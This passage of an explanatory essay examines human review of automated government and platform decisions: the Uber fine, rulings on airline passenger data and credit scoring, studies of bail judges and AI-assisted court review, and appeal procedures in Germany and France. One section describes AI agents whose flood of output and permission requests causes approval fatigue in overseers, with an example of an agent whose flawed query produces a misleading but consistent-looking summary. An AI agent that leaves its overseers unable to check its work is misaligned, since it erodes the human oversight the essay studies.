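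Uber called the fine disproportionate and said its policies include human review and a chance to dispute suspensions. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. The AP says Uber sometimes did so for drivers with low ratings. Uber's records of who closed those accounts should help settle the dispute.

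Uber also argued that the problem affected few people, because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Dividing the fine by that number gives about €6.5 million per driver, but the number covers one year and one reason for deactivation, and doesn't show how many drivers lost income during temporary blocks. The AP set the fine as a fraction of turnover, and PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) calculates the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, against a maximum of 4%. Uber has appealed, and no court had made a final decision as of early October.

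The fine is better evidence of when a review must happen than of how thorough it must be, because the AP found that no person was involved. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a person should have looked at these decisions first, so the AP evidently did not think a later chance to object was enough. A platform that fears fraud could keep a reviewer on duty at all hours, or let the software hold back only the disputed fare until someone has checked it. Holding back one fare may still harm a driver, but it is less likely than the loss of a week's work to affect them significantly.

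### Passenger data and written criteria

Police forces in the EU use airline booking data to look for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send these data to national passenger information units. The units' software compares the data with police databases and preset criteria, and staff must review each match by non-automated means before passing it on. In June 2022, the EU Court of Justice upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly (case C-817/19).

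The Court was concerned partly because the software made mistakes. In 2018 and 2019, individual review showed that at least five out of six people the software matched had been matched wrongly. The Court held that member states must give the reviewers clear and precise rules. The units must also set objective criteria for checking whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in such crimes, and whether the software has discriminated. They must document the review so that others can check whether it was lawful. Where appropriate, the authorities that receive a match must prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the software's.

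The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria without human involvement. It reasoned that reviewers might be unable to understand why such a system had produced a match, which could make their review ineffective. This is stricter than the AP's approach, which is to train reviewers or give them an expert colleague.

Written criteria limit a reviewer's freedom, while the AP wants to leave room for facts that nobody anticipated. Criteria can leave that room if they specify what the reviewer must check without limiting what else the reviewer may consider. The housing agency could, for example, forbid reviewers to confirm a refusal based on payroll income before checking whether the record includes back pay. The outcome of the warehouse worker's case would then no longer depend on which reviewer opened it. The judgment doesn't require the agency to adopt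 such criteria, because it interprets a directive on passenger data that expressly requires individual review.

The Court also ruled that the unit must not pass a match on unless the review produces a reasonable suspicion. The housing agency could similarly hold back any refusal that its reviewer can't support with evidence. But the claimant would still get no help with rent while the claim is undecided, so the agency would need a deadline after which it makes a provisional payment until someone has phoned the employer.

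## Whether reviewers catch errors and bias

Reviewers who have authority, evidence and time may still approve wrong decisions. Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that they usually do. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings from around the world on human oversight of government software. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that an official keeps discretion over the final decision, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input.

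Green first objects that people can't do what these policies expect. Most of the research he cites shows people following wrong advice, rejecting good advice and struggling to tell the difference. He also objects that the policies make faulty software look safe and shift the blame for its mistakes to junior staff. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. All three companies behind the system blamed the officers, as did the police chief, who has admitted that the system is wrong 96% of the time.

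He finds a related problem in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult the score as long as they kept their discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can only improve sentences by changing some of them, so a court that wants this improvement can't also insist that the score have no effect.

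The objection about false security depends on the objection about ability, because relying on reviewers is a mistake only if they fail, though Green thinks the shift in blame would do harm even if they were reliable. Judging whether reviewers fail means asking whether they notice wrong outputs, whether their overrides make decisions more accurate, and whether they reduce discrimination or add to it. A reviewer can do well on one of these and badly on another, and the evidence on each has changed since Green wrote.

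### Noticing a wrong output

Automation bias can cause errors of omission, in which a reviewer does nothing because the software raised no alarm. The housing agency would miss a wrong payment with a low score this way. It can also cause errors of commission, in which a reviewer follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence, as when someone confirms the warehouse worker's refusal with her payslips open. According to research that Green cites, training can reduce automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, even when people are also explicitly told to verify the output.

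Police in London made errors of commission with live facial recognition, judging the system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. Green mentions an exception, a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of their software's errors.

Between 2019 and 2021, Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen published a series of experiments on how people use risk scores. Laypeople predicted how defendants or borrowers would behave, some with access to a model's score. The score made their predictions more accurate on average. But they were poor judges of when to trust it, and usually made the prediction worse when they departed from it. Explaining the score to them didn't help, but having them make their own prediction before seeing it did, which supports showing the housing agency's reviewers the income records first.

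In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, participants who saw a risk score also gave more weight to risk and less to other considerations, apparently without noticing. A benefits reviewer who sees a high score might similarly look for signs of dishonesty instead of asking why two income records disagree.

In several of these older studies, explanations helped less than researchers had hoped. People sometimes trusted a wrong recommendation more because it came with an explanation, even when the explanation had nothing to do with how the software worked. Later research suggests that an account of how the software reasoned can increase over-reliance, while a pointer to evidence that the reader can check may reduce it. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*.

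### The Los Angeles default judgments

A court can grant a default judgment when the person being sued doesn't respond. In debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles, only 6% of defendants respond. Staff review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in such cases each year and have about four minutes to check each one against more than a dozen legal requirements.

Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which a company had bought someone's debt and the court had granted a default judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a claim filed too late. Another 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% contained errors that the company should have had to correct first. A case could have more than one problem. The court had rejected none of the requests in a random sample, although six had defects of the most serious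 kind. The short review time, four minutes for about 55 pages, probably explains much of what the reviewers missed. Automation bias can't explain it, because no AI advice misled them.

The researchers then built an assistant that assesses each legal requirement and links its answer to quotations in the case file. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave some of them access to it. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Compared with unaided students, those who had the assistant:

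- judged 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements correctly;
- took about 26% less time per requirement;
- caught 17 of the 18 defects that should have reduced an award, instead of 11;
- caught 9 of the 11 defects that should have prevented a judgment, instead of 8;
- caught 12 of the 19 problems with the debtor's address, instead of 13.

The gains in overall accuracy and speed are statistically solid, but the counts of individual defects are too small to prove much. Students who used the assistant caught most of its mistakes. They accepted some that unaided students avoided, but on balance its advice helped them. On six of the seven requirements they were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, which suggests they weren't just copying it, though those differences could be due to chance.

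The study may exaggerate the benefit because when a student ran out of time, the researchers counted the remaining requirements as satisfied, which would hurt the slower, unaided group more. The assistant ran on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that is now far behind the best. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but its users would get less practice at finding them.

This is the best recent evidence that people can use AI advice without accepting it blindly. The assistant helped because students could open the page and read the sentence it relied on. The housing agency's score of 74 comes with no such source. If the screen showed the payroll entry behind the score next to the payslips, reviewers would have something much closer to what the students had.

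### Agents that act in many steps

Newer systems called AI agents make checking harder in a different way. They can carry out a long task, choosing their own steps and tools. In a benefits agency, an agent might collect the payroll record, write to the employer, read the reply and draft the refusal. Suppose it asks the employer how much the warehouse worker received last month, when it should ask for her usual wage. The employer truthfully confirms the larger sum, which includes her back pay. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary will see that the payroll record and the employer agree.

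Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who oversee agents gradually lose the ability to do it. An agent produces plans, messages and results faster than anyone can read them, and it repeatedly asks for permission. Users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers have taken shortcuts too, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

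Mitchell and colleagues connect this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. Mitchell's team recommends pausing deliberately at important steps, rotating staff to protect their attention, and giving them regular work that keeps up their knowledge of the subject.

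Their paper argues from other people's research and doesn't test whether the remedies work. Much of its evidence comes from programmers and office workers who use AI for their own tasks. A benefits reviewer has less personal interest in getting the agent to finish, but could lose practice in the same way.

### The outcomes that nobody observes

It is harder to measure whether overrides improve decisions, because a decision often prevents the outcome that would show whether it was right. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether he would have come back to court. A lender never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Researchers can't estimate these missing outcomes from released defendants alone, because judges release the people they consider safest.

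The results depend heavily on what is assumed about how detained defendants would have behaved if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a large study of bail judges, tried the simplest approach, assuming the best or the worst about everyone in detention. Depending on the assumption, anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges made worse decisions than the algorithm.

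The researchers got a usable estimate from the way the court assigns cases. Which judge a defendant gets depends largely on who is on duty, so different judges see similar defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone, and their results approximate what would happen if the court detained nobody. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who later missed court or were arrested again. They fitted a line through the points and estimated that this share would be 14.7% at a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for groups of defendants with lower risk scores to estimate what would happen if the court released everyone below a given score.

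A randomised trial offers another solution. Suppose a judge handles 2,000 cases and sees a risk score in a random half of them. The judge releases 800 people in each half, of whom 120 commit an offence without the score and 100 with it. Because the cases were split at random, each half should contain about the same number of people who would offend if released. If that number is 200, the judge needlessly detains 120 people without the score and 100 with it, so total errors fall from 240 to 200. If it is 250, the judge needlessly detains 70 and 50, and total errors fall from 190 to 150. The improvement is 40 either way, so the researchers can measure it without knowing the true number.

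This method can compare a judge who sees the score with one who doesn't. It can't fully show how the score would perform alone, because the score would release some people whom the judge detained in both halves of the trial. To address this, *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from a newer trial of the same kind in Utah and records everything the judges could see, including the text of police affidavits. The researchers can then compare detained defendants with similar ones whom judges released, but they have to assume that nothing outside the record, such as a defendant's manner in court, influenced the judge.

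Benefits agencies have an easier task than courts because whether the warehouse worker qualified last month is a fact about the past, which an auditor can check even though the agency refused her. An agency that never investigates its refusals is therefore choosing not to find out which ones were wrong.

### Judges against the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. The law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release, 54% of recommendations to detain, and 18% of all recommendations.

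An override isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose the algorithm recommends releasing 80 defendants out of 100, and a cautious judge releases only the 70 with the lowest scores. She has overridden it ten times but agrees with it about who is riskier. The researchers therefore asked whether the people each judge released caused less trouble than the same number of people with the lowest scores. In this example the two groups are identical, so the judge would do no better or worse than the algorithm. This method improves on some of the studies Green cites, which show that judges detain more people than an algorithm recommends. Detaining more people may be harsh, but it doesn't by itself show that judges are bad at predicting.

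By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Their overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The version of Angelova and colleagues' paper published in the Review of Economic Studies also reports the 90% figure.

The researchers also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had chosen at random. Of the defendants whom the judges released, 15.9% later missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the court had released everyone or chosen whom to release at random. The 69% figure is imprecise, with a margin of error from roughly 41% to 97%, but the finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is much firmer.

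That is strong evidence against assuming that an official's second opinion improves a prediction, but it is less relevant to officials who investigate. These judges usually made up their minds from the written report, before a hearing that generally lasted under five minutes and in which they rarely asked the defendant anything. They were trying to predict the future from a page of facts, many of which the algorithm had already used. A benefits reviewer who phones an employer about back pay is instead gathering new information about something that has already happened.

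### What the better judges did differently

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and not just by luck. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, judges who did one point worse than the algorithm in the first half did, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Experience, race, gender, political party and legal training didn't predict which judges were better. Only a career in law enforcement did, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

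The difference seems to lie in how judges used information that the algorithm ignored. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug or alcohol problems and finances when setting bail, while the weaker ones gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overrated facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, and misconduct didn't fall.

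The better judges were also more likely to attach conditions such as drug treatment or counselling, while weaker judges tended to require money. This evidence is suggestive, because the researchers couldn't reliably grade individual judges and compared a group that probably did better with one that probably did worse. But an agency can still use it to teach reviewers which facts outside the model matter for the decision and which only feel important.

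Pressure alone doesn't seem to make reviewers better. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing competitive elections became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges soon returned to their earlier behaviour, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. They were probably protecting themselves from blame, much as the Polish employment staff did when they left wrong profiles uncorrected.

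The way software presents its output can matter as much as what it predicts. Kentucky's judges were already receiving predictions of each defendant's risk when the state added recommendations in June 2011. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) cites Albright's study of bail decisions from 2011 to 2013, which found that the recommendations had an independent effect on judges' decisions, since the predictions stayed the same. A judge who follows an official recommendation may feel safer if the case goes wrong. The housing agency could expect reviewers to treat "74, refuse" differently from "74", and could test both versions before choosing one.

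### Whether a score helps the judge

A trial in Wisconsin tested whether a score improves a judge's decisions. Researchers randomly varied whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score for pretrial decisions. An early analysis of preliminary data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found that the score had little overall effect on what the judge decided.

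Ben-Michael, Greiner and Imai (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, later found that giving the judge a score didn't make cash bail decisions more accurate either. They also found that the score alone did worse than the judge, which weighs against using the mid-Atlantic study as a case for removing judges everywhere. Both results can be true, because the two courts used different scores and the two studies counted errors differently. The mid-Atlantic city's tool was also built for its own population, which may have made it harder for judges to outperform.

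*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, concludes that AI advice has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It also finds that researchers still know little about how judges respond to such advice and why their responses differ. A court that buys a risk score to improve its decisions should therefore not assume that the score will change them.

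### Reducing discrimination or adding to it

Review can correct errors and still make discrimination worse. Suppose the housing agency's 500 wrong refusals are split evenly between immigrants and native-born claimants. Its reviewers correct 100 of these refusals, but 90 of the corrections are for native-born claimants, perhaps because their papers are easier to read. Immigrants then account for 240 of the remaining 400 wrong refusals, or 60%, up from half.

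Green cites several studies from before 2022 in which American judges made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score. Introducing a score in those places increased racial disparities in detention, even when the score treated equal defendants equally. Green and Chen's lay participants also showed racial bias in how they used the scores.

Results differed in other courts. The preliminary Wisconsin data suggested that the score made the judge more lenient towards women at all levels of risk and stricter towards men with high scores, without substantially changing racial differences. In the mid-Atlantic city, about a third of the judges produced smaller disparities than the algorithm did between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk. The judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer, so an agency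 may not have to choose between accuracy and fairness when it selects and trains reviewers.

One explanation for biased overrides is selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits one's stereotypes. Researchers tested this in two experiments with 1,509 people in the Netherlands, who made decisions about schoolteachers' employment. Participants saw a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more inclined to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. With both sources, they followed it more readily when it was negative about a teacher from a group they might hold stereotypes about.

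A reviewer may give the benefit of the doubt to claimants from some groups and not others, yet still look independent because she reads the file, regularly overrides the software and gives reasons. The bias shows only when someone compares her decisions across groups.

### The EU's experiment with a discriminatory adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments on whether reviewers stop a biased system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy in 2023. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose which person in each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed addition task or decided how much of a sum of money to pay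 back. The professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well on the task or repaid more.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first group, of 460 people, had no AI. The second, of 474, received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The third, of 477, received advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

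The warning made no visible difference, because the professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. They favoured women when they worked without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and favoured men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. The European Commission (2025) concluded in its summary that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

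The professionals often went against the AI, though. Even when it graded one applicant clearly above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either AI. So a discriminatory system can shift the outcome for a whole group even if reviewers ignore much of its advice, and an agency can't infer from a high override rate that its reviewers are filtering out bias.

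Gaudeul and colleagues also checked whether the AI made people freer to act on their own prejudices. The professionals' stated preferences had about the same influence on their choices whether they used the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. The AI's bias added to their own without strengthening or weakening it.

Incentives may explain part of the result. The experiment paid people for choosing applicants who performed well, but not for treating applicants equally. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the participants described a similar pressure at work. They saw themselves as representing their employer, put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness and were reluctant to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Permission to override the system helps employees little if they don't know which overrides their employer would support.

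### From the laboratory to the office

Most experiments use people who don't do the job, and none of the studies closely resembles a benefits agency:

| Study | Who decided | Consequences | What they could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen | Laypeople | None for the people described | A short profile and a score |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | HR and banking professionals | Small payments | Six characteristics and the AI's grades |
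| Worledge and colleagues | Law students | None for the parties | The whole case file and cited advice |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | A Wisconsin court | Real bail decisions | The ordinary court record, with or without a score |
| Angelova and colleagues | Bail judges | Real bail decisions | A written report with scores |

Some laboratory findings also apply to professionals. Laypeople usually made predictions worse when they departed from a score, and so did most of the bail judges. Experience didn't prevent the judges' errors, perhaps because a judge who needlessly detains someone never finds out. Participants in the EU experiment similarly complained that they received no feedback on whether they or the AI had been right, so they had no way to learn when to trust it.

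Reviewers' tendency to simply follow the system carries over less well from one setting to another. The bail judges rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain, and the HR and banking professionals ignored much of the advice they got, but London's police officers trusted their system far too much. Training may therefore have to correct opposite errors, teaching police officers to doubt a match and judges to doubt their reasons for departing from a score.

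Selective adherence may depend on recent events as well as the job. When the Dutch researchers repeated their experiment with 1,345 civil servants, the participants did not follow advice more readily when it matched stereotypes. This was shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused many parents of fraud. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the improvement might fade as officials forget the scandal, and an agency shouldn't assume that one good result will last.

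The Los Angeles results could be better or worse in a real court. Staff know the cases much better than students with 80 minutes of training, so they might catch more of the assistant's mistakes. But they have four minutes per case instead of ten and no checklist as clear as the one in the experiment. They would also use the assistant for months, long enough to become careless or to learn where it goes wrong. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court to find out.

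## A second decision by a person when someone objects

Nobody at the housing agency knows that the warehouse worker's pay last month included wages her employer owed her from earlier. A first reviewer with 14 minutes and her payslips might work this out, but she can simply tell the agency. An objection procedure should get that information to an official who can act on it. For many automated decisions, Article 22 of the GDPR guarantees human intervention, a chance to respond and a way to contest the result. It does not set out a procedure, so the organisation has to design one.

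### From the refusal letter to the objection

If the refusal letter doesn't mention software, the worker may assume that an official weighed her claim and disbelieved her, when nobody read the claim. French authorities must state in an individual decision that they used an algorithm. *France* (Lanna, 2026) lists three further duties: to publish general information about their algorithms, to explain on request how they used one in a particular decision, and to disclose its source code. Most claimants will get more from the individual explanation than from the code, which may interest a journalist or a programmer.

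The agency could put that explanation in the letter instead of waiting for a request. The GDPR allows it a month to answer a request for reasons. If claimants have 30 days to object and the agency takes the full month, a claimant who asks on the day the letter arrives will get her answer about when her right to object expires. If the agency can't give reasons at once, it should count the 30 days from the day it gives them.

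Objecting should take little effort. *Außergerichtliches Rechtsbehelfsverfahren*, a set of slides by Dickhöfer, a judge at the Düsseldorf finance court, describes a taxpayer who emails the tax office as soon as the assessment arrives. The office has to treat the email as a formal objection.

The agency also has to decide whether to require people to give reasons for objecting. Reasons give the reviewer something to investigate, but requiring them will put off people who can tell that a refusal is wrong and can't explain why. It seems better to accept a bare "I disagree" and have the reviewer phone to ask what happened.

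### What reasons the person can demand

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. The main judgment on what this means is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025, case C-203/22).

A mobile phone company refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency argued in court that this was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It still gave her no more information, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already told her enough. The information she had received included a score that made her look very creditworthy,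 which was at odds with the refusal.

She went to court again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed the information the agency had to give her. The list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The Vienna court then asked the EU Court how much of this the GDPR requires.

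The EU Court held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The person must be able to understand which of her data the software used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Complex software does not excuse the organisation from explaining it. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. If the agency's real assessment differed from the one it had shown her, it also had to explain the difference.

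The warehouse worker would see the mistake immediately if the letter said, "According to the payroll record, you earned €4,200 last month. If the record had listed the €1,500 you declared, your score would have been 45 and we would have paid you" (the figures are invented). A letter that said only "your score of 74 exceeds our threshold of 70" would be useless to her, and the model's formula would be little better.

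The €4,200 matters as much as the comparison, because a letter saying only that a lower income would have produced a lower score would be true but would not help her. The Court treats access to the data as a separate right under the same article, so a person who asks for an explanation should ask for her data in the same message.

The Court ruled that if an organisation such as the credit agency believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled that a country can't decide the outcome in advance, as Austrian law had done by generally excluding access whenever it would compromise a business secret.

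This is a sensible compromise, because someone independent can check the secret material without publishing it, but it is slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling of October 2019 and the EU Court's judgment of February 2025, and the case then still had to go back to Vienna. That is longer than most people would wait for a phone contract or anyone could wait for rent. The judgment is probably most useful as a standard for organisations to apply when they write their letters.

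### While the objection is pending

Next, the agency has to decide whether an objection suspends the original decision. If the agency has stopped an existing benefit, suspension means that payments continue until the reviewer decides. A worker whose new claim was refused has no payments to continue, so she needs a provisional payment instead.

Provisional payments cost the agency money and can harm recipients, who may have to repay them if their objection fails. Suppose that 100 refused claimants object in a month, that half of them are entitled to the benefit, and that it is €600 a month. Paying all of them for a month costs €60,000, of which €30,000 goes to people who are not entitled to it. If the agency pays by the week and decides within a week, it risks about a quarter as much. It could also limit provisional payments to people who would otherwise lose their home, but it would then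 have to assess who is in that position.

### A reviewer who starts afresh

The second reviewer should be someone who did not take part in the first decision, because an official who confirmed a refusal would have to admit a mistake to reverse it. With four reviewers, the housing agency can easily pass an objection to a different one. However, that person may be reluctant to overrule a colleague at the next desk, especially one who will review their own cases next week. A separate objections team would avoid this but would cost more.

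If software made the first decision alone, the person reviewing the objection has no earlier opinion of their own to defend. They should still read the evidence, including the objection, before seeing the score, just as a person reviewing a first decision should see the score only after reading the evidence.

The agency must also settle what the reviewer may consider:

- **New evidence.** The worker probably didn't send payslips with her original claim, because nobody asked for them. If the reviewer can look only at what was in the file, the refusal will stand.
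- **New facts.** If she has lost her job since the refusal, the reviewer could take that into account or tell her to claim again. Taking it into account is quicker for her, but the agency should then say from which date it is paying.
- **A worse result.** A complete re-examination may show that someone was getting too much. If objecting can cost people money, some with good claims will keep quiet. The agency could rule this out, or warn the person first and let her withdraw.

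The fastest correction is often to fix the payroll figure and run the software again. If the software now approves the claim, the worker is unlikely to object that no person reviewed it. If it rejects the claim again, an official has to decide, because rerunning the software doesn't count as a second decision.

The answer should respond to what she said. If the reviewer rejects her explanation about back pay, the agency should tell her in the letter which document contradicts it and how to go to court. The agency should also record what the reviewer read, whom they phoned, what they decided and what caused any error. Without a record of the cause, it can't tell a typing mistake from a fault that affects every employee of the same company.

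### Payment orders

Some European courts have long used automation first and involved people only when someone objects. A creditor who expects no dispute can ask for a payment order, which becomes enforceable if the debtor doesn't oppose it. Germany began to automate these orders in October 1982 and has done so in every state since 2009, according to *Die maschinelle Bearbeitung der gerichtlichen Mahnverfahren* (2021), a brochure by the states' justice administrations. Automation was meant to speed up the process. Šijanski and Barber explain that under the German code of civil procedure, courts that use automation should deal with a submission by the next business day.

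The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1896/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) created a similar order for cross-border claims and expressly allows an automated examination. The German rules in this comparison come from the European e-Justice Portal's *European payment order*:

| | European payment order | German payment order |
|---|---|---|
| What the court checks | The formal requirements and whether the claim appears founded, using only the application form | The formal requirements, but not whether the claim is justified |
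| Time to oppose | 30 days after the debtor receives the order | Two weeks, or later if the court has not yet issued an enforcement order |
| What the debtor must write | That they contest the claim, without reasons | A written statement of opposition; the form is optional |
| If the debtor opposes | The case moves to ordinary civil or small claims proceedings, unless the creditor asked to end it | Enforcement stops, and ordinary proceedings follow if either side applies for them |
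| If the debtor does nothing | The court declares the order enforceable | The creditor can get an enforcement order, which the debtor can contest for another two weeks |

Suppose a furniture shop in a neighbouring country claims €600 from the warehouse worker for a sofa that she sent back. The shop has to describe its evidence and declare that its information is true to the best of its knowledge, but software checking the form can't detect that the sofa is back in the shop's warehouse. To object, the worker only has to return the opposition form that came with the order. She doesn't have to give reasons or have a lawyer. The European Commission (2015) points out that the ordinary procedure then allows her defence to be considered in full.

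The European order must also state that the court issued it solely on the creditor's information, which the court did not verify. Agencies should copy this. A refusal letter could begin, "Software refused your claim. No official has read it." This would give people a much better reason to object than a letter with an official's printed signature, though some agencies would find it embarrassing.

Payment orders work because opposing one is easy and stops the creditor. In Germany, a creditor with a weak claim may then simply drop it, in which case the debtor never has to prove anything. A refused benefit claimant is in a worse position. Her objection doesn't put any money in her account, and she usually has to show that she qualifies. An agency can't justify automatic refusals just by pointing out that courts automate payment orders, unless it also decides objections quickly or pays people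 while they wait. (It couldn't use the European procedure itself, which excludes social security.)

The system's weakness is that it treats silence as agreement. The regulation allows delivery to the debtor's mailbox without proof that anyone opened the letter, if the address is certain. Someone who spends six weeks in hospital could come home to an enforceable debt. Germany's second two-week period reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

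### German tax assessments

German tax offices may also assess tax entirely by software, based on the taxpayer's return and the information they already hold, unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case (section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, reproduced in Haufe's *Abgabenordnung § 155 Steuerfestsetzung*). *Modern Faces of the Principle of Public Investigation* (2020) describes the risk-management systems that check these returns. This differs from the payment order because the tax office at least compares the return with other data.

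An automated assessment has full legal effect, and a taxpayer can challenge it like one made by an official, according to Legal 500. Dickhöfer writes that after an objection, the tax office must re-examine the whole case. It can't just check whether the software ran correctly. If a teacher objects because the software ignored her travel costs, for example, the official should also notice that it counted her salary twice.

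The taxpayer gets one such re-examination, because the Fiscal Code does not permit an objection to the ruling on an objection (LawEuro, *Seventh Part. Out-of-court proceedings for legal remedy*). The next step is a court. This limit seems reasonable if the re-examination is thorough, since a second internal review would mostly add delay.

Section 175b of the code also covers errors in data that employers and other third parties send to the tax office. In the English version published by juris, it requires the office to cancel or amend an assessment if the office treated such data as the taxpayer's own and they were wrong to the taxpayer's disadvantage. The rule doesn't mention an objection. A similar rule would require the housing agency to correct its refusal of the warehouse worker once it learned about the back pay, even if she had never complained.

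### The French rule on appeals

France lets public authorities make some individual decisions by algorithm alone, but not the decision on an appeal. In 2018, opponents of the law that widened this permission argued that officials would give up their own judgment of people's situations. The Conseil constitutionnel (2018), France's Constitutional Council, upheld the law in decision 2018-765 DC because of the conditions attached to it:

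- The authority must state that it used an algorithm and explain the algorithm's main features to the person on request.
- The person must be able to appeal to the administration, which must then decide without relying exclusively on the algorithm. A court can also review the decision and demand information about the algorithm.
- The algorithm must not use sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or religion.

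The Council concluded from the first condition that an authority can't use an algorithm as the sole basis for a decision if it can't explain how the algorithm works without revealing a legally protected secret. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, by contrast, the company may keep using its secret model while a court or authority decides how much to disclose. The French rule is better for claimants, who don't have to litigate over the secret. It is also easier to justify for a public authority than for a company, because the authority has no competitors, though its software supplier may have some.

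The authority must also control the algorithm well enough to explain in detail how it treated the person. The Council therefore ruled that an authority cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. This restriction is narrower than the EU Court's objection to self-learning systems for screening airline passengers, because a French authority can use a model that learns from new cases if it approves each change first.

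The word "exclusively" allows an official deciding an appeal to look at the original score, and even to run the software again, as long as the decision also rests on something else. Merely signing the new result should not be enough, because the decision would still rest on the algorithm alone.

An earlier amendment, reproduced in the Sénat's *Aperçu de l'amendement* (2022), would have restricted the first decision as well. Software could have decided alone only when it strictly applied legal rules to facts the authority had established by other means. Under that amendment, the housing agency could not have automatically refused the warehouse worker based on an unverified payroll record. The conditions the Council reviewed do not include this limit, so French claimants depend more on the appeal.

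All of this applies only to decisions made entirely by an algorithm, which gives authorities a reason to describe their decisions as partly automated. According to a report on Vie publique, a French public information site, court rulings and research have raised persistent questions about how much people contribute to such decisions. An appeal to a person who reads the file is useful for partly automated decisions too.

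### How many errors objections correct

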